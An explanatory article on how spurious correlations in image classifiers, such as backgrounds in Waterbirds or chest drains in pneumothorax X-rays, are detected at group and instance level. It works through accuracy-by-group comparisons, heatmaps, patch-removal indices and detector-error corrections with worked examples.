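# Detecting Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers at Group Level and Instance Level

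## What a spurious correlation is and what each level of detection asks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class label, such as "waterbird" or "collapsed lung". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers give the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels don't include the reason a picture belongs to its class, so the network can learn to rely on any feature that tends to appear with a label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall the well-known cases of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and another that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

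Snow and copyright tags are *spurious cues*, image features that occur with a class label in the data but do not make the image a member of that class. A *spurious correlation* is the statistical link between such a cue and the label across a set of images. A *core feature*, such as the shape of the wolf, does make the image a member of its class. The literature also uses the terms shortcut, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a model uses. This distinction is useful because a correlation can exist in a dataset without affecting the classifier.

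Which features count as core depends on the task. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be a distraction. Spurious correlations have two origins, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Some exist in the world, because waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. In both cases, someone who knows the task has to decide what is spurious, because it can't be determined from the images alone.

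### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. The drain is therefore correlated with the diagnosis because it is used in treatment, although it isn't a sign of the disease.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a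 random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. The overall figure hides the failure that matters most, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The effect is larger when the correlation is deliberately made strong. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the X-rays with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of those without it showed none. A standard network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where the drain and the disease were either both present or both absent. On images with only one of the two, it reached 0.23, which is far worse than guessing, because it mostly ranked X-rays with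 a drain but no pneumothorax above those with a pneumothorax but no drain.

The size of the effect varies between models and evaluations. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports a test on 3,062 X-rays from one centre, in which tubes could leave established algorithms unable to distinguish X-rays with pneumothorax from those without in some subgroups. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from X-rays together with text. Five of them did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of one of the six and found a small gap, with AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.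 But a neural network had supplied the drain labels for their X-rays without pneumothorax, and three of the five images they inspected by eye contained a drain despite a "no drain" label, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Most research on the problem uses a dataset deliberately built to contain the cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created one such benchmark, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

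A *group* consists of all images with the same class and cue value, and a *group label* identifies the group an image belongs to. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. The spurious correlation holds in the *majority groups* and fails in the *minority groups*. The accuracies in the table come from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, where Kumar (2026) trained a standard classifier once and tested it on each group.

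| Group | Kind | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | majority | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | minority | 184 | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | minority | 56 | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | majority | 1,057 | 22.0% | 93.6% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 57.3%. *Average accuracy* depends on how common each group is. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. Kumar calculates the share of correct answers on that test set and gets 85.8%. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, and report an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. With the same weights, the accuracies in the table average about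 97%. The two classifiers therefore perform almost equally well, although their published averages differ by more than 11 points.

Groups can also be empty. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation so that the cue must occur with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this kind of restriction, arguing that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The wider definition seems better for detection, because if every waterbird in a collection were on water and every landbird on land, the classifier could rely entirely on the background, and comparing groups within that collection would not reveal it.

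### Why average error favours the cue

Standard training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Ye and colleagues set this average beside the loss on the worst group. In simplified notation, with $p_g$ for the share of training images in group $g$ and $L_g$ for the mean loss in that group:

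$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so they have little effect on average accuracy. The rule "water means waterbird" gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, without using any information about the bird. It misclassifies all 240 minority images, but this lowers average accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

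Kina and Petersen describe the same tendency in terms of probabilities. Ordinary training tends to match a classifier's scores to how common the class is for each value of the cue. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. A classifier with accurate probabilities for that training set has to start from those odds, and only strong evidence from the bird itself can outweigh them.

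A large network can fail to learn the bird as well because it can memorise a few dozen exceptions instead. Sagawa and colleagues trained their network until it classified all the training images correctly, including those from minority groups, and it still got 40% of the worst group wrong at test time. The order of learning also matters, because networks tend to learn easy features before hard ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows this on Waterbirds, where the part of the network's output that comes from the spurious feature settles much faster than the part that comes from the core feature.

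LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a two-layer network learns a spurious cue first, and exponentially fast. The inputs are lists of $d$ entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone is informative. The third entry is the cue, and it agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. After as much training data as would suffice to learn the true rule without the cue, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as $d$ grows. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero, so it applies only to extreme correlations. For a fixed $\lambda$, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network can eventually learn the true rule, though it keeps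 the cue as well.

The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description length is the length of the rule plus the length of the data given the rule. A simple cue has a short description but leaves errors, and encoding those errors takes more bits as the dataset grows, until a complicated core feature gives a shorter total. Networks followed this predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. On this account, networks trained on small datasets are at particular risk of relying on simple spurious cues.

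### Two levels of detection

The spurious cue in Waterbirds is known to be the background, but a hospital's image archive has no group labels and may contain a cue that nobody has thought of. Methods for finding such cues differ in the inputs they need and the outputs they produce.

*Instance-level detection* returns a score, flag or explanation for one image. For a chest X-ray, the result might be that the pneumothorax score depended mainly on the chest drain. *Group-level detection* takes a set of images and returns a pattern that some of them share, along with those images or a description of them. For the same archive, the result might be a list of missed pneumothorax cases and the observation that they lack chest drains. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They object that group-level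 work mostly relies on features that people can easily identify, such as hair colour, and so does not transfer to datasets that lack them.

At the instance level there are two separate questions. The first is whether the classifier relied on the cue for a particular prediction, which can be asked about any image, including one from outside the training set. Kang and colleagues approach this by removing one small patch of the image at a time and comparing the effect of patches outside the object's bounding box with the effect of those inside. The second is whether a training image is unusual or mislabelled, which concerns its place in the training data. Kumar, for example, flags a training image if blurring it changes the predicted class. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A gull over the sea is an ordinary training image, yet the classifier may recognise it by the sea alone.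 A gull in a bamboo forest is unusual even if the classifier recognises it by the bird's shape. A mislabelled image may have nothing to do with any cue.

Three tools recur at both levels. One is the *attribution heatmap*, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Delzer and Bender's version starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. In one of their examples, a classifier for smiling faces was trained on images in which most of the smiling faces had a bolder watermark, and the heatmaps highlight the watermark.

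An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an image, arranged so that similar images get similar lists. Some models embed text in the same space. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model for slice discovery, the search for subsets of images, called *slices*, that share an attribute and on which the classifier does badly. Because images and text share a space, *Domino* can also describe each slice in words.

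A *concept direction* is a direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to a recognisable feature. To find one for chest drains, a researcher records the network's activations for X-rays with and without drains and fits a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary represents "drain". The classifier's sensitivity to drains is measured by how much the class score changes along that direction. Delzer and Bender take all the example images from one class because the direction would otherwise mix the drain with the disease.

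"Instance" and "group" have other meanings elsewhere. Here an instance is a whole image, but in object detection "instance-level" refers to single objects within an image, so three birds in one photograph are three instances. In fairness research a "group" is usually demographic, as when Sourget and colleagues compare patients by age, sex and race. That meaning can overlap with the one used here. Sagawa and colleagues also study a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

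The main families of methods, with what each needs and returns, are these:

| Method family | Level | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps and patch removal | instance | a trained classifier and one image; for a score, also the object's location | a map or score of what the prediction relied on |
| Training-image flags | instance | labelled training images and a classifier trained on them | a flag or score for each training image |
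| Accuracy by group | group | a trained classifier and test images with group labels | an accuracy for each group |
| Slice discovery | group | a trained classifier, labelled images and their embeddings | subsets with many errors, sometimes with a description |
| Clustering of heatmaps | group | heatmaps for many images | sets of images with similar heatmaps, for a person to interpret |
| Concept-direction tests | group | example images with and without a suspected cue, and access to the network's internal layers | the classifier's sensitivity to that cue |

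## Why single images cannot establish a shared pattern

A spurious correlation is a pattern across a set of images, so a single image cannot establish it. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation coefficient between class and background is 0.87, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. In the test set, the coefficient is 0, because *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. A picture of a gull over the sea could come from either set, so finding out whether gulls and sea backgrounds are correlated requires counting birds and backgrounds across the other images.

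The claim that a classifier uses a correlation is about how it treats images in general. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital and carry its watermark. When people see a heatmap highlight the watermark and conclude that the model relies on it, they mean that the model is likely to rely on it in any image with the watermark. The heatmap covers only one image, so they are inferring how the model treats the others.

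### The two quantities side by side

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's prediction for image $x$, and $y$ the true class. The group-level quantity is the change in how often the classifier predicts "waterbird" when the background goes from land to water, with the class held fixed:

$$D_y = P(f(x)=\text{waterbird} \mid y, \text{water}) - P(f(x)=\text{waterbird} \mid y, \text{land})$$

The instance-level quantity concerns one image. If $x'$ is the same image with the cue removed or replaced, then

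$$I(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } f(x') \neq f(x), \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Holding the class fixed matters because the mix of birds differs between backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so even a perfect classifier that ignored the background would predict "waterbird" far more often for water than for land. But its $D_y$ would be zero within each class. For Kumar's standard classifier, the test accuracies give a $D_y$ of 36.3 percentage points for waterbirds (93.6% minus 57.3%) and 21.9 points for landbirds (22.2% minus 0.3%).

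If the choice of background had nothing to do with the individual bird, $D_y$ equals the share of birds whose prediction would change to "waterbird" on a water background, minus the share whose prediction would change away from "waterbird". Many instance-level tests on a fair sample of images therefore add up to group-level evidence, though one test adds very little. If an engineer picks an image at random and finds $I(x)=1$, the result rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the cue decides fewer than 5% of the predictions. In practice, people tend to pick striking images, which makes the inference even weaker.

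Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measured one cue at both the group level and the instance level. Their classifier detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs, and most photographs of rackets also show a person. It found 86.6% of the rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without, a group-level gap of 45.4 points. They then covered the people with grey boxes in images that had both, and the prediction changed in 63% of cases and stayed the same in the other 37%. The 63% and the 45.4 points need not agree, because racket photographs without people may differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket, and the grey boxes may themselves affect the prediction.

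Plumb and colleagues also show an image whose heatmap suggests that the classifier did not rely on the person. The classifier no longer detected a racket when they removed the person, but it still detected one when they removed only the racket.

### Four cases

A cue can decide a prediction or not, and the prediction can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
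|---|---|---|
| **Cue decided it** | a gull over the sea, recognised by the sea | a gull in a bamboo forest, called a landbird because of the bamboo |
| **Cue did not decide it** | a gull in a bamboo forest, recognised by its shape | a half-hidden gull, called a landbird on any background |

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar scheme for a classifier that labels people in photographs as men or women. People judge whether the heatmap for each image lies on relevant features. In one image, the classifier is right, but the heatmap lies on a bicycle rather than the man. In another, the heatmap lies on a man's beard, but the classifier is wrong. Human judgement of a heatmap is a less direct measure than removing the cue, as the racket image shows, but the cases are the same.

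Comparing an image's prediction with its label shows which column of the table it belongs in, and removing the cue shows which row. A list of errors therefore covers only the right-hand column. It includes some errors unrelated to the cue and omits every image on which the cue gave the right answer. Gao and colleagues found that this omission mattered when they retrained their classifier with corrected heatmaps. The classifier's heatmaps improved more when the corrections covered images with unreasonable heatmaps than when they covered only images with wrong predictions. Using both sets worked best.

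### A classifier that reads only the background

If a classifier predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background, changing the background changes its prediction on all 4,795 training images. $I(x)=1$ for every image, and $D_y$ is 100 points for both classes. The classifier is wrong only on the 240 minority images, so a list of its errors omits the other 4,555 (95% of the set), where it also relies on the background but predicts correctly.

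Now suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, at random. This isn't far-fetched, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Of the 240 real errors, about 235 still look like errors, because the other 5 have a wrong label that happens to match the wrong prediction. Of the 4,555 correct predictions, about 91 now look wrong:

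$$0.98 \times 240 + 0.02 \times 4{,}555 \approx 235 + 91 = 326$$

About 28% of the apparent errors (91 of 326) are unrelated to the background. They are mislabeled images of ordinary birds on ordinary backgrounds.

Mislabelling is worst in the smallest group. Among the images labelled "waterbird" that have a land background and that the classifier predicted to be "landbird", about 55 show real waterbirds and about 70 show mislabelled landbirds. Someone who opened one of these images to see how the classifier fails would therefore be more likely to find a labelling error.

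Label errors can also distort a group comparison by making the sets differ in more than the cue. Suppose the perfect classifier, which looks only at the bird, is scored against the same faulty labels. Among training images labeled "waterbird", it predicts "waterbird" for 99.6% of those on water but only 44% of those on land, because more than half of those on land are mislabeled landbirds. The 56-point gap suggests heavy reliance on the background, which the classifier ignores. In the balanced test set, the same 2% error rate affects both backgrounds equally, and the gap disappears.

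Real networks can come close to the background-only classifier. After one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified 6.7% of the worst test group correctly, where the background rule would get none right. The network also misclassified 93% of the worst training group, so its training errors would have revealed the problem. After 300 passes, it made no training errors but still did badly on the worst test group.

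New images do not necessarily help. Delzer and Bender point out that validation data, the images engineers set aside to check a model, often contain the same correlation as the training data. The background-only classifier would score 95% on such a set. It would score 50% on the Waterbirds validation set, which is deliberately balanced, with 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. If those 1,199 images had the same mix as the training set, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land. An accuracy near 57% measured on 14 images has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 133 images.

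### Why a poor detector can still reveal a shared cue

Comparing sets requires knowing which images contain the cue. Without annotations, an automatic detector has to identify them, and it will make mistakes. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, these mistakes do not change the direction of a difference between two sets.

Suppose the detector finds the cue in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it (the true-positive rate), and reports it in a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't (the false-positive rate). If a fraction $p$ of a set really contains the cue, the expected fraction of positive reports is

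$$q = \alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,p$$

For two sets with true prevalences $p_1$ and $p_2$, the $\beta$ on its own cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$q_1 - q_2 = (\alpha - \beta)(p_1 - p_2)$$

The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $\alpha - \beta$. If the detector does better than chance, so that $\alpha > \beta$, the observed difference has the right sign on average. Anyone who has measured both rates can recover the size of the true difference by dividing by $\alpha - \beta$.

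For example, let $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and let the cue occur in 50% of one set and 20% of the other. The detector flags 40% of the first set and 22% of the second. The observed gap is 18 percentage points instead of 30, but it has the correct sign. The same detector is unreliable for single images. In the second set, 14% of all images are true positives and 8% are false positives, so a flagged image contains the cue only 64% of the time. In the first set, a quarter of the unflagged images contain the cue.

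The errors average out only if there are enough images. With two separate random samples of $m$ images each, the standard error of the observed gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.22 \times 0.78}{m}}$$

With 10 images per set, the standard error of the measured gap is 20 points, which is larger than the true gap of 18 points, and the measured gap will have the wrong sign roughly one time in five. With 100 images per set, the standard error is 6.4 points, and the chance of a wrong sign drops to about 1 in 400.

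Parent and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For sets of $k$ and $n$ images, the observed difference lies within $\epsilon$ of $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true difference, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

If the shrunken difference is larger than $\epsilon$, its sign is guaranteed. The bound is conservative because it holds for any prevalence and any error rates. At 95% confidence, two sets of 100 images give an $\epsilon$ of 21 points, which is too large to guarantee the sign in the example. A guarantee would require 136 images per set.

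### When the detector's errors differ between the sets

The cancellation depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ being the same in both sets. Suppose the detector finds the cue in only 30% of the images that contain it in the first set, but still finds it in 70% in the second. It then reports the cue in 20% of the first set and 22% of the second, so the measured difference has the wrong sign, and adding more images would only make that result look more certain.

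Epidemiologists have long used the same formula because medical tests also make mistakes. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use it to correct an HIV prevalence of 5.3%, measured with a rapid test, to 2.4%. The correction improves the estimate for the population but doesn't identify which of the 12 positive results were false. To compare groups, they advise estimating the error rates separately in each group unless there is reason to assume that they are equal. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show that even small differences in these rates can bias the comparison. When the test caught 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, with no false positives, the estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high. With the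 two rates swapped, it was typically 4% too low.

Image collections can easily violate the assumption. In the chest X-ray study by Pedersen and colleagues, a neural network supplied the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, so there is little reason to expect equal error rates in both classes. A captioning model might mention the sea behind a sparrow, where it is surprising, and omit it behind a gull. Checking a few dozen images from each set by hand would give rough estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for both, and would be worth doing before trusting the sign.

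### How SPELUNKA works and what it found

SPELUNKA applies the comparison to image search with vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a text. It needs no class labels or list of suspected cues. The input is a set of pictures of one kind of thing, such as televisions. A captioning model describes each picture, a language model extracts the objects and descriptors from the caption, and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television". The vision-language model being tested then ranks the pictures for a query. SPELUNKA compares each word's frequency in the top-ranked pictures with its frequency in the whole set, and reports the word if a 95% interval for the difference, based on 1,000 random resamplings, excludes zero.

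In the clearest test, Parent and colleagues planted a cue by turning a random half of a set of television pictures grey, then searched the set for "expensive" with a model called CLIP. SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature, and none of the top 20 pictures were grey. Because the grey pictures were chosen at random, this is good evidence that CLIP's ranking depended on colour. Nobody could have learned this from a single high-ranking colour picture, since half of the set was in colour.

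The evidence on natural data is more mixed. In FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the captions mentioned an Asian woman 18.7 points more often among one model's top results for "person" than in the whole collection. The team repeated the search on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign as in the first. This repetition is more convincing than the intervals, because a method that tests many words will find some differences by chance. However, the captioning model could make different errors on top-ranked pictures than on others, and those errors could recur in the second collection. Three captioning models gave broadly similar results, which makes this explanation less likely, though they may share some errors.

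Parent and colleagues also tested whether the words they found could predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%. With 16 words per query, the average AUROC over six queries was 0.93. A version of *Domino* adapted to the task scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on the same queries. With only two words, SPELUNKA's score for jewellery was 0.56, close to chance. High scores show that the words are associated with the ranking, but not whether they are spurious, since "bracelet" may be a good reason to rank a picture highly for "jewellery".

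The Waterbirds experiment provides weaker evidence than the others. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent words in the captions for the test images. This shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but word frequency alone does not establish a difference between two sets, and backgrounds and bird types are uncorrelated in that test set.

### From a proven pattern back to one image

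Group results also cannot establish whether the cue changed a particular prediction. A reliable gap between groups shows only that it changed some. Kumar's classifier recognised more than half of the waterbirds on land, even though the background favoured the wrong class, so it would have recognised many of the waterbirds on water whatever the background.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far group figures can settle such questions. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Here the cause is the background and the outcome is the prediction. Let $r_1$ be the rate of the outcome with the cause and $r_0$ the rate without it. If nothing else differs systematically between the two sets, the probability of necessity, $PN$, lies between these limits:

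$$\frac{\max(0,\; r_1 - r_0)}{r_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(r_1,\; 1 - r_0)}{r_1}$$

Applied to Kumar's test accuracies, the limits are as follows:

| Image and prediction | Rate on this background | Rate on the other | Share that the background decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, called waterbird (right) | 93.6% | 57.3% | 39–46% |
| Landbird on land, called landbird (right) | 99.7% | 77.8% | 22% |
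| Waterbird on land, called landbird (wrong) | 42.7% | 6.4% | 85–100% |
| Landbird on water, called waterbird (wrong) | 22.2% | 0.3% | 99–100% |

The group accuracies are nearly enough to establish the cause of each error in the minority groups. The classifier almost never labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, so when it makes this mistake on water, the water is almost certainly the cause. For any one correct prediction in the majority groups, however, the background probably did not decide the result. Of the roughly 601 waterbirds on water that the classifier recognised, it would have missed between 233 and 274 on land. These are fewer than half, and the accuracies cannot be used to identify which ones they are.

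Courts face the same problem when someone sues over an illness that has several possible causes. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required that the exposure at least double the risk, which puts the probability of necessity above one half. A water background makes the classifier only 1.6 times as likely to recognise a waterbird.

Even these limits assume that the backgrounds were assigned independently of the birds, which is reasonable for Waterbirds because its makers pasted them in. Patients with chest drains differ from those without in other ways too, because they have already been diagnosed and treated. Those differences may account for part of any gap in accuracy between the two groups, in which case the formula can misstate the drain's role even for the average patient. To learn whether the drain determined the prediction for one X-ray, someone has to alter that X-ray and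 run the classifier again.

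## Checking what a single prediction relied on

If someone already suspects a cue, they can easily alter it in the image and run the classifier again. Otherwise, they can use an attribution heatmap to examine all parts of the image at once and judge whether the highlighted parts belong to the object.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a heatmap method called LIME that needs no access to the inside of the classifier. LIME divides an image into regions of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then looks for weights $w$ that predict those outputs from the list of visible regions. In simplified notation:

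$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ has a 1 for each visible region and a 0 for each grey one, $f(z)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the class, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Only a few regions may have a nonzero weight, to keep the result readable. A large positive weight means the class was more probable when the region was visible.

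To test whether such maps help people, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The team showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw heatmaps for the same ten photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

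That is a large change, but the conditions were favourable because snow is easy to see and both mistakes suggested that the classifier was relying on it. The students also answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked again without heatmaps, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the pictures for longer.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a cue that LIME cannot show. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the cue is the colour of the whole image, so no single region stands out.

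### Removing one patch at a time

Greying out part of a photograph produces a picture unlike those in the training set. The prediction may then change because of the grey shape itself, a problem called missingness bias. Kang and colleagues give examples in which a standard convolutional network misclassifies a partly masked tennis ball as a mousetrap and a masked hen as a spotlight.

Their own method uses vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a list. The list can have any length, so it is possible to delete a patch without putting anything in its place. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The method first records the model's confidence $\hat y$ in the true class. It then deletes patch $k$, records the new confidence $\hat y_{-k}$, puts the patch back and goes on to the next one. The influence of a patch is the fall in confidence:

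$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

The 196 values form a heatmap. To turn it into a score, Kang and colleagues use the box that human annotators drew around the object. Let $B_{in}$ be the $n_{in}$ patches inside the box and $B_{out}$ the $n_{out}$ patches outside it. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) compares the mean influence of the two sets, and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) compares the single most influential patch in each:

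$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{out}}\sum_{k \in B_{out}} \Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{in}}\sum_{k \in B_{in}} \Delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in B_{out}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in B_{in}} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the outside mattered more than the inside, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a spurious correlation.

A-TSI and M-TSI can differ widely for the same image. Suppose the box covers 40 patches, and removing one of them lowers confidence by 1 percentage point on average and by 5 at most. Outside the box, a watermark covers two patches, each of which lowers confidence by 10 points when removed, and the other 154 patches have no effect. The mean influence outside is 20/156, or 0.13 points, so A-TSI is 0.13, which suggests no problem. M-TSI is 10/5 = 2, which reveals the watermark's influence. Kang and colleagues recommend M-TSI for this reason, and show ImageNet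 photographs in which it detects watermarks.

Neither index is well suited to a cue that fills the background. If a classifier uses the sea to recognise a gull, deleting one patch of sea leaves many others with the same information, and confidence may hardly change. The classifier in the previous section that uses only the background could therefore have values of $\Delta_k$ near zero everywhere, and a ratio of two such values means little. In Kang and colleagues' measurements on correctly classified images, removing the most influential patch lowered the confidence of an ordinary supervised model by 6 points on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 20 points.

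### What the indices show on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, about 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches. Their three models have the same architecture but learned in different ways. The first learned from labels. DINO learned to imitate a teacher network, and MAE learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. The mean scores were:

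| Index | Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI | all three models right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI | all three models right | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The paper concludes that models rely more on relevant features when they classify correctly. M-TSI supports this for all three models, but A-TSI contradicts it for two of them, where it is lower for the harder images. The M-TSI result also depends on object size. For boxes of up to 40 patches, the supervised model's mean M-TSI rises from 0.88 on the easier images to 1.63 on the harder ones. For boxes of more than 80 patches, the harder images have the lower mean in both the supervised model and MAE. The evidence for the conclusion is therefore weaker than the M-TSI averages suggest.

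Small boxes also raise M-TSI for a purely statistical reason. With a box of 40 patches, the index divides the largest of the 156 influences outside the box by the largest of the 40 inside it. Even if all the influences were random noise from the same distribution, the largest of 156 would tend to be higher than the largest of 40.

A more serious difficulty is that $\Delta_k$ measures confidence in the true class, even when the model predicts another one. For example, the classifier labels the gull in a bamboo forest a landbird because of the bamboo. Removing a patch of bamboo should make "waterbird" more likely, so $\Delta_k$ is negative. The patch then lowers A-TSI, and it doesn't affect M-TSI as long as any other patch outside the box has a higher value. The indices can therefore miss the cue that caused this kind of error. They are easier to interpret for correct predictions, where a positive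 $\Delta_k$ means that the patch supported the answer.

The differences between models are clearer. On the images that all three classified correctly, DINO had the lowest mean on both indices. The training method therefore appears to affect how much a network uses the surroundings, even when the architecture is the same.

### Is everything outside the box spurious?

Both indices treat the box as the boundary between core and spurious features, which can be wrong. Among correctly classified images, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest mean M-TSI in all three models, between 2.56 and 4.99. A photograph of a space bar usually shows the rest of the keyboard, which is outside the box but is good evidence for a space bar. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, so the model has to use the table and the players. Whether this context counts as spurious depends on the task, as it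 does for bird backgrounds.

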